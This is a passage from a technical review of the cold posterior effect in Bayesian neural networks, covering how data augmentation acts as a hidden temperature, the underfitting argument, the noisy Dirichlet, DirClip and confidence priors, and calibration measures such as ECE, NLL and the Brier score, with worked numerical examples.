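They also sampled the posterior much more accurately, with full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its path using gradients from the whole training set. It then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for simulation error. For a ResNet-20 on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, one sample took 70,248 gradient evaluations. They did three runs of 290 samples each on 512 specialised processors and discarded the first 50 samples of each run.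 Together, the runs took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training set in ordinary training.

At T = 1, these ensembles had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than a single trained network or an ensemble of 50 such networks on CIFAR-10, its 100-class version CIFAR-100, and IMDB. Separate runs agreed closely on 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Some individual weights still differed between runs, so the sampling was imperfect.

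Two details limit what we can conclude from this. First, Izmailov and colleagues never used augmentation with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, because randomly augmented copies make the posterior density random. Second, their evidence that augmentation causes the effect comes from running Wenzel and colleagues' code with augmentation switched off, which removed the effect. Changing the batch normalisation made little difference.

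The second is that their main comparison of temperatures with the accurate sampler used IMDB, not images. They tried T = 10, 3, 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03, and T = 1 gave the highest accuracy and log-likelihood. Colder runs needed much smaller steps, 0.0000003 at T = 0.03 compared with 0.00001 at T = 1. Augmentation cannot explain why this result differs from the earlier one on IMDB, because neither group augmented the reviews. Both the sampler and the prior variance changed, the variance from 1 to about 1/40, and either change could explain the difference.

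At T = 1, the accurate ensembles did worse than every other method tested on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Under strong corruption, even a single trained network beat them. Lowering the temperature made their predictions much more robust to noise.

### How augmentation hides a warm temperature

Suppose each training image has K altered copies t₁(x), …, t_K(x), and the sampler picks one at random whenever it uses the image. Kapoor and colleagues work out which posterior this samples. For a batch of size B, the estimated gradient of U is

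−(n/B) · Σ over the batch of ∇ log p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ) − ∇ log p(θ)

The long-run behaviour of the sampler depends on the average of this estimate over batches and copies. Each copy has probability 1/K, so the average is

−Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/K) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ) − ∇ log p(θ)

Since (1/K)·log p is the logarithm of p^(1/K), the sampler draws from

p(θ) · ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ)^(1/K)

This is a likelihood-tempered posterior for the enlarged dataset at temperature K. Kapoor and colleagues show that variational inference leads to the same expression.

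The K factors for one image multiply to the geometric mean of the true label's probabilities on its K copies. If a network gives the true label 0.9 on a photograph and 0.6 on its mirror image, the image contributes a factor of √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.735. If the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it contributes a factor of 0.0995.

How much evidence the label loses depends on how similar the copies are. If all K copies are identical, the geometric mean is the ordinary likelihood and no evidence is lost. If the predictions for the copies are unrelated, each copy gets 1/K of a label. With ten classes and a uniform prior for each copy, the earlier formula gives the true label an average probability of 0.101 for K = 100, compared with 0.1 for guessing and 0.182 for a single unaltered image.

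Setting T = 1/K restores a full label for each of the K copies. This is right if the copies are unrelated, but if they are identical it counts the same label K times. Real copies are partly related, so the right temperature lies between 1/K and 1. If 100 crops carry as much information as ten independent pictures, for example, it is 0.1.

Kapoor and colleagues checked the extreme case with Gaussian process regression, placing the copies so far from the originals that the model treated them as unrelated. The fit became looser as K increased from 1 to 4 to 10, as the formula predicts. They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of augmentation and looked for the temperature with the lowest test NLL.

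| Augmentation | Approximate K | 1/K | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips, or vertical flips | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Crops, or crops with flips | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, which blends many different distortions | very large | close to 0 | 0.0001 or lower |

The order matches the derivation, and the best temperature for flips and crops is no colder than 1/K, as expected if the copies overlap. The result for flips is also evidence against data curation as the main cause of the effect on CIFAR-10, because the labels are equally clean under any augmentation, yet the best temperature with flips alone was 1.

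### Why augmentation is not the whole explanation

The hidden warm temperature does not seem to be the only reason cooling helps. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (2022) built a likelihood that handles the copies properly, and the cold posterior effect remained. Their model averages the network's predictions over all copies of an image and applies the likelihood to the average. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, averaging the probabilities gives 0.5 instead of 0.0995.

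Nabarro and colleagues conclude that the model without augmentation is wrong, and that the effect's absence there is an artefact. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, since nobody labels a photograph by considering all its crops. They built a proper augmentation likelihood, but it gave no significant benefit over tempering and was much harder to sample. The experiment therefore rules out the improper likelihood as the sole cause, but does not show whether the new likelihood still implies too little confidence.

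*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) shows that, in simplified models, the temperature acts as an effective sample size for the augmented data. The best temperature depends on how correlated the augmented copies are and on how far the network already ignores the alteration that produced them. For example, a network designed to give a photograph and its mirror image the same prediction learns nothing from the flipped copy.

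Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) looked for the effect without augmentation in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. They found settings in which augmentation, curation or a poor prior each produced it on its own. For example, training on a small part of the dataset produced it without augmentation. They conclude that no single cause explains every case.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that there are several causes but argue that all of them make the model assume too much label noise. They also suspect that small datasets add a separate problem by leaving the posterior too wide in some directions of weight space. They think data augmentation largely explains why cooling helps, since most published demonstrations of the effect used it.

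### Cooling always lowers the average training loss

Zhang looks for what these causes have in common, and finds it in underfitting. The argument concerns likelihood tempering. Let L(θ) be the total log-likelihood of the n training labels and β = 1/T, and define

Z(β) = ∫ p(θ) · exp(β·L(θ)) dθ

This is the constant that normalises the tempered posterior. Differentiating its logarithm once gives the posterior average of L, and differentiating again gives the posterior variance of L:

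d log Z / dβ = average of L

d² log Z / dβ² = variance of L

The average training loss per example is −1/n times the average of L, so

d(average training loss) / dβ = −(1/n) · variance of L

This is why cooling never raises the training loss. The loss stays the same only if every set of weights under the posterior has the same likelihood, in which case the posterior equals the prior.

In the toy network with one weight and one picture, the average training loss is 0.638 at T = 1 and 0.550 at T = 0.5. The variance of L at T = 1 is 0.101, so the initial slope of the loss with respect to 1/T is −0.101. Halving T raises 1/T from 1 to 2, and the loss drops by 0.088, a little less than that slope suggests. For 50,000 images and a standard deviation of 100 in L, the slope of the loss per image would be −10,000/50,000 = −0.2. Going from T = 1 to T = 0.91 raises 1/T by about 0.1, so it would lower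 the loss by about 0.02 per image.

Cooling can therefore improve predictions only by moving to a posterior that fits the training labels better. If the test loss also falls, the cooled posterior has lower training and test loss than the posterior at T = 1, which therefore underfits by Zhang's definition. Slight cooling can help only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits in this sense.

This result follows largely from the definition of underfitting. Cooling always lowers the training loss, so saying that the T = 1 posterior underfits adds little to saying that slight cooling lowers the test loss. Zhang also derives a necessary condition, that the average training loss at T = 1 is above the lowest loss any weights can reach, but this holds for nearly every posterior with some spread. The theorem is still useful because it shows that, under likelihood tempering, a cold temperature cannot help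 by preventing the network from overfitting the training labels.

The result need not hold for full tempering, which also sharpens the prior. Suppose the toy network's prior gives the weights −1, 0 and 1 probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Its average training loss rises from 0.682 at T = 1 to 0.691 at T = 0.5, because cooling the prior puts more probability on w = 0. Zhang uses this difference to explain why experiments disagree. With likelihood tempering on MNIST, a larger network underfitted less and gained less from cooling, whereas Wenzel and colleagues, who used full tempering, found that larger networks needed colder temperatures.

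### A check from samples at T = 1

The same mathematics gives the slope of the test loss without any sampling at other temperatures. For a new example, let P be the probability that the posterior predictive gives to the true label. Then

d log P / dβ = (average of L, weighting each θ by its probability for the true label) − (plain average of L)

The weighted average is what the average of L would become if the model also learned from the new example. So slight cooling lowers the test loss exactly when learning one more example would, on average, improve the fit to the original training labels. We can turn this into a check:

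1. Draw a set of networks from the posterior at T = 1, and compute the total training log-likelihood L of each. If the sampler used augmentation, average the log-likelihood over the copies.
2. For each validation example, record the probability that each network gives to the true label.
3. Use these probabilities, divided by their sum, as weights for an average of L, and subtract the plain average.
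4. Average the differences over the validation set. A positive result means that slightly colder temperatures lower the validation NLL, and a negative one favours warmer temperatures.

Suppose three networks have L = −98, −100 and −102, and give the true label of a validation image probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The plain average of L is −100, and the average weighted by these probabilities is −99.81, which is 0.19 higher. Raising β from 1 to 1.1 should then lower the NLL of this image by about 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019. When the ensemble is recomputed at β = 1.1, the NLL falls from 0.357 to 0.338.

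The check applies only to small changes in temperature. Zhang acknowledges that a definition based on the slope at T = 1 misses cases in which the loss improves only at much colder temperatures. The estimate is also noisy with few networks, because L can differ by hundreds from one network to the next, so the check is worth repeating with separate sets of samples.

A related formula describes the average test loss of individual networks, rather than the loss of their combined prediction. As cooling raises β, this average falls at a rate equal to the posterior covariance between a network's total training loss and its expected test loss. Cooling therefore lowers the average if networks that do better on the training data also do better on new data. Zhang tested how augmentation affects this on MNIST, using 10 sampled networks and three random seeds. Standard augmentation made cooling more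 useful. When a fixed permutation scrambled the training images' pixels instead, destroying the digits' local structure, cooling raised the average test loss.

### The inference method changes the size of the effect

Cooling can improve predictions even when the posterior is exact, as in regression with an overestimated noise level, but approximation errors can add to the effect. Besides the four prior families described earlier, Cheng and colleagues varied the inference method. They ran seven methods on three image datasets, with full tempering and no data augmentation. The models were small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

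| Method | How it represents the posterior | What T scales | Effect of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | a separate Gaussian for each weight | the reward for spreading out | pronounced |
| Linear Laplace | one Gaussian around the MAP point | the variance of the Gaussian | mixed |
| SVGD, WGD | several networks whose weights repel each other | the strength of the repulsion | weak |
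| Function-space SVGD and WGD | several networks whose predictions repel each other | the strength of the repulsion | slight but visible |

Bayes by Backprop and IVON are variational methods that fit Gaussians but optimise them differently. SVGD and WGD move a group of networks towards weights with high posterior density, while a repulsion term keeps the networks apart.

The variational methods performed worst overall, even at their best temperatures. The groups of repelling networks often matched or beat ordinary training, and T = 1 was usually close to the best for them. Because the prior families gave similar results, Cheng and colleagues advise choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and then comparing simple priors.

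Because the experiments used no augmentation, they are good evidence for a separate cause, but they are weaker evidence for how the methods rank. They covered only small grids of learning rates and batch sizes, with three random seeds. The settings were chosen by validation accuracy, which may disadvantage methods whose strength is calibrated probabilities.

*Gaussian mean field variational inference can overestimate predictive variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why the variational methods performed poorly. "Mean field" means that the approximation treats all weights as independent. According to Cheng and colleagues, such methods can make the weights too certain while making the predictions too uncertain, and cooling partly corrects the predictions. The two papers share two authors, so this explanation is not independent.

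A small regression model shows how both errors can occur together. It has ten weights with standard normal priors and one observation of their sum, with noise variance 0.01. The observation nearly fixes the sum but barely constrains any single weight. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this, because it requires some weights to fall when others rise. The best independent fit gives every weight a small variance, and these variances add up to too much uncertainty in the sum.

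| Variance of | Exact posterior, T = 1 | Independent Gaussians, T = 1 | Independent Gaussians, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one weight | 0.90 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| the sum of all ten | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| the difference between two weights | 2.0 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

At T = 1 the approximation gives the sum ten times too much variance, and likelihood tempering at T = 0.1 corrects this almost exactly. In a classifier, similar excess variance would pull the averaged probabilities towards uniform, so a cold temperature would improve predictions on inputs like the training data even if the model and its prior were right. But cooling worsens predictions that depend on the difference between two weights, as the last row shows. These predictions should be very uncertain because the data don't constrain that difference. The approximation's variance for it is already a hundred times too small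 at T = 1, and cooling makes it a thousand times too small.

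## Getting the same effect from a prior instead of a temperature

Cooling often improves predictions, but Wenzel and colleagues object that it departs from the Bayesian framework. A categorical likelihood raised to a power no longer sums to one over the classes, so the tempered posterior need not be the posterior of any model of the labels. Some researchers look for a valid model that would produce the tempered likelihood, while others keep the ordinary likelihood and change the prior.

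### Is a tempered likelihood still a likelihood?

In the earlier example at T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 became 0.64 and 0.04, which sum to 0.68 instead of one. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* argues that the tempered posterior is nevertheless an ordinary posterior, for a model whose likelihood is proportional to p(y | x, θ)^(1/T). Wenzel and colleagues call this argument wrong. A likelihood has to sum to one over the classes for every setting of the weights. Dividing by Σₖ pₖ^(1/T) ensures this, but it gives the renormalised softmax, which has a different posterior.

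The argument does hold for regression with a fixed noise variance, because the normalizing constant is then the same for all weights. The paper's example is Gaussian.

Wenzel and colleagues found a way to repair the classification case. For T below 1, they assign the missing 0.32 of probability to an extra class that never occurs, so the probabilities sum to one and the posterior is exactly the tempered one. They rejected the idea because a Bayesian who knows that an event is impossible should give it zero probability. Kapoor and colleagues reply that including an unobserved class is not necessarily unreasonable. Under Aitchison's account of curation, the extra class corresponds to the images that the collector threw out.

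Without such an explanation, though, much of the evidence comes from a class we invented. If a network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the extra class gets 0.9 at T = 0.5. Under this model, 90% of such images should carry the extra label. None does, so every training image counts against the uncertain prediction. Adding a class also fails for warm temperatures. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.894 and 0.447, which sum to more than one, leaving no probability for the extra class.

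Kapoor and colleagues prefer to say that the model observes 1/T labels for each image. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. At T = 0.5, two independent labels are both "cat" with probability 0.64, both "dog" with probability 0.04, and different with probability 0.32, so the probabilities sum to 1. This is a valid model of two labels, but the dataset has only one per image. Under this interpretation, cold temperatures still count labels more than once, which needs a separate justification, such as knowing that the labels are almost free of noise. The interpretation also can't be taken literally at T = 0.3, which would require 3.33 labels.

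### Splitting the power into a likelihood and a prior

As mentioned earlier, a tempered posterior is also the ordinary posterior for a renormalised softmax with a changed prior. Zeno and colleagues proved this for classification, and Zhang extends the result. The proof multiplies and divides the tempered likelihood by the same sum:

p_y^(1/T) = [ p_y^(1/T) / Σₖ pₖ^(1/T) ] · Σₖ pₖ^(1/T)

The part in brackets is a proper likelihood. The sum after it does not involve the label, so we can move it into the prior. With two classes and p for the probability of "cat", the two parts are

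new probability of "cat" = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

new prior ∝ old prior × ∏ᵢ (pᵢ^(1/T) + (1 − pᵢ)^(1/T))

where the product runs over the training inputs. The table applies this to the toy network with one weight and one picture of a cat, at T = 0.1.

| Weight w | Old prior | Factor | New prior | New likelihood of "cat" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.0436 | 0.479 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |
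| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0020 | 0.043 | 0.5 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0436 | 0.479 | 0.99995 | 0.957 |

The posterior is the same as the one from likelihood tempering earlier. The new prior removes nearly all the mass from w = 0, which predicts 0.5 for each class, before the label is observed. It gives w = −1, which is wrong about the picture, as much mass as w = 1, so the label only determines which of these two values the posterior favours.

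A prior that depends on the training inputs is unusual but legitimate, because Bayes' rule for a classifier takes the inputs as given. Zhang notes that researchers leave them out of the prior mainly because such a prior is hard to specify. However, this prior gains a factor for every training image, so its influence does not shrink as the data grow. In the toy network, each further image of this kind would favour the confident weights over w = 0 by another factor of 22, whatever its label.

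The rewritten model also makes different predictions from the original. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* itself notes that two models can have the same posterior and still give different predictions for a new label.

In the toy network at T = 0.5, the new likelihood gives "cat" a posterior predictive probability of 0.659, while the usual averaging of ordinary softmax outputs gives 0.596. The rewriting therefore justifies the cold posterior, but not this averaging.

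*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* defends tempering without relying on a valid model of the labels. It argues that every model is misspecified, so it would be surprising if T = 1 were best, and that a tempered posterior can express our beliefs more honestly than an untempered one. This is a reason to tune T, but not a reason to favour values below 1 over values above it, and the paper concedes that theoretical results are easier to get for T above 1.

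The paper also argues that cold samples can help someone who believes in the posterior at T = 1. The average of ten samples of 10 million weights from a standard Gaussian has a length of about 1,000, although the true mean is zero. Samples drawn at T = 0.01 would bring that length down to about 100. But when Wenzel and colleagues extrapolated to an infinite ensemble, T = 1 still did worse, so a shortage of samples cannot explain the whole effect.

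### The noisy Dirichlet model

If tempering helps because it favours confident predictions on the training inputs, we can put that preference into the prior and leave the softmax alone. Widening the Gaussian prior on the weights does not achieve this, as the earlier experiments showed. Kapoor and colleagues instead put a Dirichlet prior on the predictions. Likelihood tempering raises the concentration of the observed class from 2 to 1 + 1/T and leaves the others at 1. The noisy Dirichlet model lowers the concentrations of the unobserved classes to a small number α:

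p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ᵢ Dir(α, …, 1 + α, …, α)(f(xᵢ))

Here f(xᵢ) is the vector of predicted probabilities, and 1 + α is the concentration of the observed class. Taking the label out leaves the ordinary softmax likelihood and a prior that does not depend on the labels:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ᵢ [ ∏ₖ fₖ(xᵢ)^(α − 1) ] · f_y(xᵢ)

For an isolated picture, the mean probability of the true class is (1 + α)/(Cα + 1). This is the earlier tempering formula with α in place of T. If α equals T, the two distributions have the same mean but different shapes, as the table shows for two classes.

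| | Tempering, T = 0.01 | Noisy Dirichlet, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of the true class | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Chance that it is above 0.99 | 64% | 96% |
| Chance that it is below 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.7% |

Tempering makes it nearly impossible for the network to predict a class other than the label. The noisy Dirichlet model favours near-certain predictions, whichever the class, and gives the label only its ordinary weight, so the network can still confidently predict a different class. This helps when some labels are wrong, and it may explain why the model outperformed a tuned temperature in the earlier Tiny ImageNet experiment.

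### The Gaussian approximation and its CIFAR-10 result

Kapoor and colleagues found the exact model numerically unstable and used an approximation from *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* (Milios, Camoriano and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the model to make Gaussian process classification as fast as regression. The derivation has three steps:

1. To draw from a Dirichlet distribution, draw a gamma variable with mean αₖ and variance αₖ for each class, and divide each by their sum.
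2. Replace each gamma variable with a lognormal variable that has the same mean and variance. Its logarithm is Gaussian.
3. Treat these logarithms as the logits, since softmax also takes exponentials and divides by their sum.

With αₖ = 1 + α for the observed class and αₖ = α for the others, matching the mean and variance gives

σₖ² = log(1/αₖ + 1)

μₖ = log αₖ − σₖ²/2

The loss for one picture is then Σₖ (zₖ − μₖ)²/(2σₖ²), a regression on the logits.

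| α | Target logit of the observed class | Its variance | Target logit of the other classes | Their variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 0.65 | −3.50 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | −0.33 | 0.69 | −6.91 | 4.62 |
| 0.000001 | −0.35 | 0.69 | −20.7 | 13.8 |

Implementations should use the formula of Milios and colleagues, because later papers print it differently. Kapoor and colleagues print concentrations of 1 + α for the observed class and 1 for the others. With α = 0.000001, every class would then have practically the same target, so the labels would have practically no effect. Marek and colleagues print log(1/αₖ + 1) as the standard deviation, but it is the variance.

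Milios and colleagues warn that the lognormal approximation is imperfect for small concentrations. For α = 0.01, the logarithm of the gamma variable has a mean of about −101, while the approximation gives −6.9. This inaccuracy helps stability because it keeps the logit targets moderate.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the approximation with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using α = 0.000001. The ordinary softmax likelihood reached its best accuracy at T = 0.001. The noisy Dirichlet model had roughly the same accuracy at every temperature and was close to the best result at T = 1. They describe this as the first time the cold posterior effect has been removed while using data augmentation.

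Marek and colleagues dispute that a prior alone achieved this. If we divide the approximation by the same Gaussian with every class treated as unobserved, what remains is the implied likelihood of the label. Its logarithm is

−(z_y − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²) + (z_y − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²)

where the subscript 1 marks the values for the observed class and 0 those for the others. This is quadratic in the logit. For α = 0.01 it peaks at a logit of 0.82 and falls beyond that, whereas a softmax likelihood always rises with the logit of the true class. It is not a distribution over classes either, so the approximation runs into the same objection as tempering.

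They then tested the two parts separately with a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Neither the implied prior with an ordinary softmax likelihood nor the quadratic likelihood on its own matched the test accuracy of a cold posterior.

### Why a plain Dirichlet prior diverges

With two classes and one logit z, the predicted probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the Dirichlet density is proportional to (p(1 − p))^(α − 1). For α below 1, the density rises to infinity as p approaches 0 or 1, but the area under it is finite.

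The same expression has an infinite area under it when we use it as a density over z. For large |z|, p(1 − p) is about exp(−|z|), so the expression grows like exp((1 − α)·|z|). The correct conversion multiplies by the derivative of p with respect to z, which is p(1 − p). The density then falls like exp(−α·|z|), and the area is finite. In a network, many settings of the weights give the same predictions, so this factor has no simple equivalent. Neither Kapoor and colleagues nor Marek and colleagues computed one.

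Marek and colleagues show the divergence by fixing all the weights of a trained ResNet20 except one bias, a number added to a single logit in the last layer. The Dirichlet density goes to infinity as the bias goes to plus or minus infinity. The labels do not prevent this, because the likelihood barely changes once a prediction is nearly certain and correct, while the prior density keeps rising. Both groups found that the weights diverge in practice.

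A Gaussian prior would control a single bias, since its log density falls with the square of the bias while the Dirichlet term grows only linearly. But it is not enough for a deep network. In a plain three-layer network without normalisation, doubling all the weights multiplies the logits by eight but the Gaussian penalty by only four.

### DirClip

Marek and colleagues fix the divergence by clipping each log probability at a value v, such as −10 or −50:

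log prior = Σₖ (α − 1) · max(log pₖ, v) + constant

Once a probability falls below exp(v), making it smaller no longer raises the density. The density is therefore bounded, and its product with a Gaussian prior on the weights has a finite integral. This prior is called DirClip.

The experiment used a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, with the usual flips and crops and the ordinary likelihood at T = 1. At α = 1 the prior is uniform, and the network underfit. Lowering α raised the training accuracy of the sampled networks from 88% to 99% and the test accuracy of the ensemble from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as high as a cold posterior's.

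From random starting weights, this worked only for α above 0.8. Below that, accuracy dropped to 10%, the level of guessing. The gradients explain why. If the network is almost certain of a wrong class, the likelihood raises the true logit and lowers the wrong one, closing the gap between them at a rate of 2. The prior has no information about the label and pushes towards whichever class is ahead, which widens the gap at a rate of (1 − α)·C. The true class gains only if

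α > 1 − 2/C

With ten classes this gives a threshold of 0.8, as in the experiment. At α = 0.7, the likelihood closes the gap at a rate of 2 while the prior widens it at a rate of 3. The threshold is 0.98 for 100 classes and 0.998 for 1,000, so with many classes the prior can barely differ from uniform.

The failure comes from the sampler, not the posterior. In a three-class example, about 30% of random starting points moved to a wrong class, although the region around the wrong classes held only about 1% of the posterior. Marek and colleagues avoided this by starting from a network with 100% training accuracy. This required learning rates of 0.0000001 or less, compared with 0.0001 for runs from random weights, and up to 50,000 passes through the data per sample.

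DirClip networks also make extreme predictions, a weakness that accuracy does not measure. On the training images, almost 90% of the predicted log probabilities were below the clipping value, so the networks had pushed practically every wrong class down to it. They were just as extreme on new images. With v = −50, individual networks gave the true class a log probability below −10 on almost 10% of the test images, which samples from the cold posterior never did.

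Such errors ruin the average prediction only when every network in the ensemble makes them. If all eight networks give the true class a log probability of −50, the image has a loss of 50, and one such image in a thousand adds 0.05 to the NLL. If a ninth network gives the true class a probability of 0.5, the image's loss falls to 2.9. The likelihood of the cold posterior settled after about 20 samples, whereas DirClip needed 200 to reach a similar value. Most of these comparisons used 10,000 passes per sample, which comes to 2 million passes for DirClip and about 200,000 for the cold posterior.

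### A prior that copies the cold likelihood

DirClip favours small probabilities, so it can give a less confident prediction a higher density. Marek and colleagues compare two predictions over three classes at α = 0.01. One gives 99% to a single class, and the other splits almost all the probability evenly between two classes and leaves 0.00002% for the third. The second has about 300 times the density of the first, although it is only half as confident.

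They therefore derive a prior directly from the cold likelihood. To turn the ordinary likelihood p_y into p_y^(1/T), we would have to multiply it by p_y^(1/T − 1). A prior cannot depend on the label, so they replace p_y with the largest predicted probability:

confidence prior ∝ (maxₖ pₖ)^(1/T − 1)

When the true class has the highest probability, the prior times the likelihood equals p_y^(1/T). The table compares this product with p_y^(1/T) for two classes at T = 0.1.

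| Probability of the true label | Cold likelihood | Confidence prior × ordinary likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0091 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.904 |

They differ only when the prediction is wrong, and there the difference is enormous. Even so, they have the same limit as T goes to zero. For any number of classes, the product lies between two bounds:

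p_y^(1/T) ≤ (maxₖ pₖ)^(1/T − 1) · p_y ≤ max(p_y, 1 − p_y)^(1/T − 1) · p_y

The lower bound holds because the largest probability is at least p_y. The upper bound holds because the largest probability is either p_y or the probability of another class, which is at most 1 − p_y. If all values of p_y are equally likely beforehand, the area under the lower bound is about T for small T. The upper bound adds only about T² where p_y is below 0.5. The share of wrong predictions therefore shrinks in proportion to T, and both bounds approach the Dirac delta at p_y = 1, like the cold likelihood.

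Marek and colleagues found that the distance between the cold likelihood and the upper bound is zero at T = 1, peaks around T = 0.1, where a close match would be most useful, and returns to zero as T falls further. But if the most probable weights classify every training image correctly, the two posteriors have the same curvature at those weights, so a Gaussian approximation around them would be identical for both.

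In practice, samplers cannot use the confidence prior. On the wrong side, the upper bound has a local maximum at p_y = T. To reach the right side, a sampler has to cross p_y = 0.5, where the density is only 2^(−1/T). At T = 0.01, the density is about 0.0037 at the local maximum and 8 × 10⁻³¹ at the crossing. With two classes, the wrong side holds only about 1% of the total mass at this temperature, but a sampler that starts there will almost never leave. Marek and colleagues estimate that up to half of the samples could end up on the wrong side, depending on where they start. A cold likelihood has no such barrier because it rises steadily towards p_y = 1.

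### Choosing between a temperature and a prior

A temperature is the easier choice for someone who mainly wants good predictions. It changes one constant in the loss or the sampler, works from random starting weights and needs fewer samples than DirClip. Marek and colleagues agree that cold posteriors remain the practical solution. They show that high accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not require tempering, but the amount of computation needed kept them from testing other datasets or network designs.

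The noisy Dirichlet approximation is worth trying when many labels may be wrong. Each run takes about as much compute as one with a temperature, since the method only replaces the cross-entropy with a weighted squared error on the logits. It still requires a search for a good α. Kapoor and colleagues tried six values from 0.000001 to 0.1 and found that the best one changed with the amount of label noise.

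With a prior and the ordinary softmax, unlike with a temperature, we can simulate labels from the model and compare them with real ones. Data augmentation weakens this advantage. In the earlier example, where two augmented copies give the true label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the true and wrong labels each get a likelihood of 0.0995. These sum to 0.199 rather than 1, so the likelihood is already improper before we choose a temperature or a prior. The CIFAR-10 experiments with DirClip used this kind of augmentation. A fully valid model would need either no augmentation or a proper likelihood for it, and without augmentation T = 1 may already be close to the best temperature.

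## Checking calibration and overconfidence

A colder temperature or a better prior can raise accuracy and still leave the probabilities wrong. A classifier that is right on 94% of new pictures but gives almost every prediction a confidence of 0.99 is overconfident, which accuracy alone does not reveal. Researchers usually check the probabilities with the negative log-likelihood, the Brier score, the expected calibration error and a plot called the reliability diagram.

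### The measures on a dozen predictions

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the average log probability that the classifier gives to the true labels. It is the training cross-entropy, computed on held-out data. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label:

Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − qᵢₖ)²

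Here qᵢₖ is 1 if k is the label of example i and 0 otherwise. The score ranges from 0 to 2. Some papers average over the classes instead of summing, which halves the score when there are two classes.

The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error (ECE) use only the confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class. Both start by sorting the predictions into bins by confidence. The diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence, so a calibrated classifier follows the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it. ECE averages the gaps, weighting each bin B by its share of the n predictions:

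ECE = Σ over bins of (|B|/n) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

Suppose a two-class classifier makes twelve predictions, and we use bins of width 0.2. A cross marks a wrong prediction.

| Bin | Confidences | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.52 ✗, 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.64, 0.68 ✗, 0.74, 0.78 ✗ | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.84, 0.88, 0.92, 0.94 ✗, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

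ECE = (2 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.21 + 6 × 0.09)/12 = 0.122

All three points lie below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident. Its NLL is 0.663 and its Brier score is 0.444. A classifier that always gave each class probability 0.5 would score 0.693 and 0.5, so by NLL these predictions are barely better than guessing, although eight of the twelve are right.

### What each measure misses

ECE depends on the bins. The same twelve predictions have an ECE of 0.168 with bins of width 0.1 and 0.365 with a separate bin for each prediction. In wide bins, errors can cancel. The predictions at 0.84 and 0.88 are both right, so they look underconfident on their own, but in the wide bin they offset part of the overconfidence above 0.9. Narrow bins mostly measure chance variation. Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, a bin with 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 has an average gap of about 0.03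 between accuracy and confidence by chance.

A classifier can also have a low ECE without being accurate. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 is right 10% of the time at 10% confidence, so its ECE is zero. Its NLL is 2.30 and its Brier score is 0.90, both poor. ECE uses only the predicted class's probability, so it doesn't measure whether the remaining probability went to plausible alternatives.

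NLL and the Brier score are both lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. But they depend on both accuracy and calibration, so a worse score does not show which of the two got worse. NLL is very sensitive to confident mistakes. In the example, the wrong prediction at 0.94 contributes 2.81 of the total loss of 7.95. One mistake can add only a limited amount to the Brier score, and even less to ECE. An extreme error on one picture in a thousand, like those of the DirClip networks, can change the ECE by at most 0.001.

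A reliability diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, as Guo and colleagues point out. In the example, the bin with the largest gap contains four predictions, so it helps to print the counts under the bins.

These measures can also move in opposite directions during training. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and saw the test error fall from 29% to 27% while the test NLL rose. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

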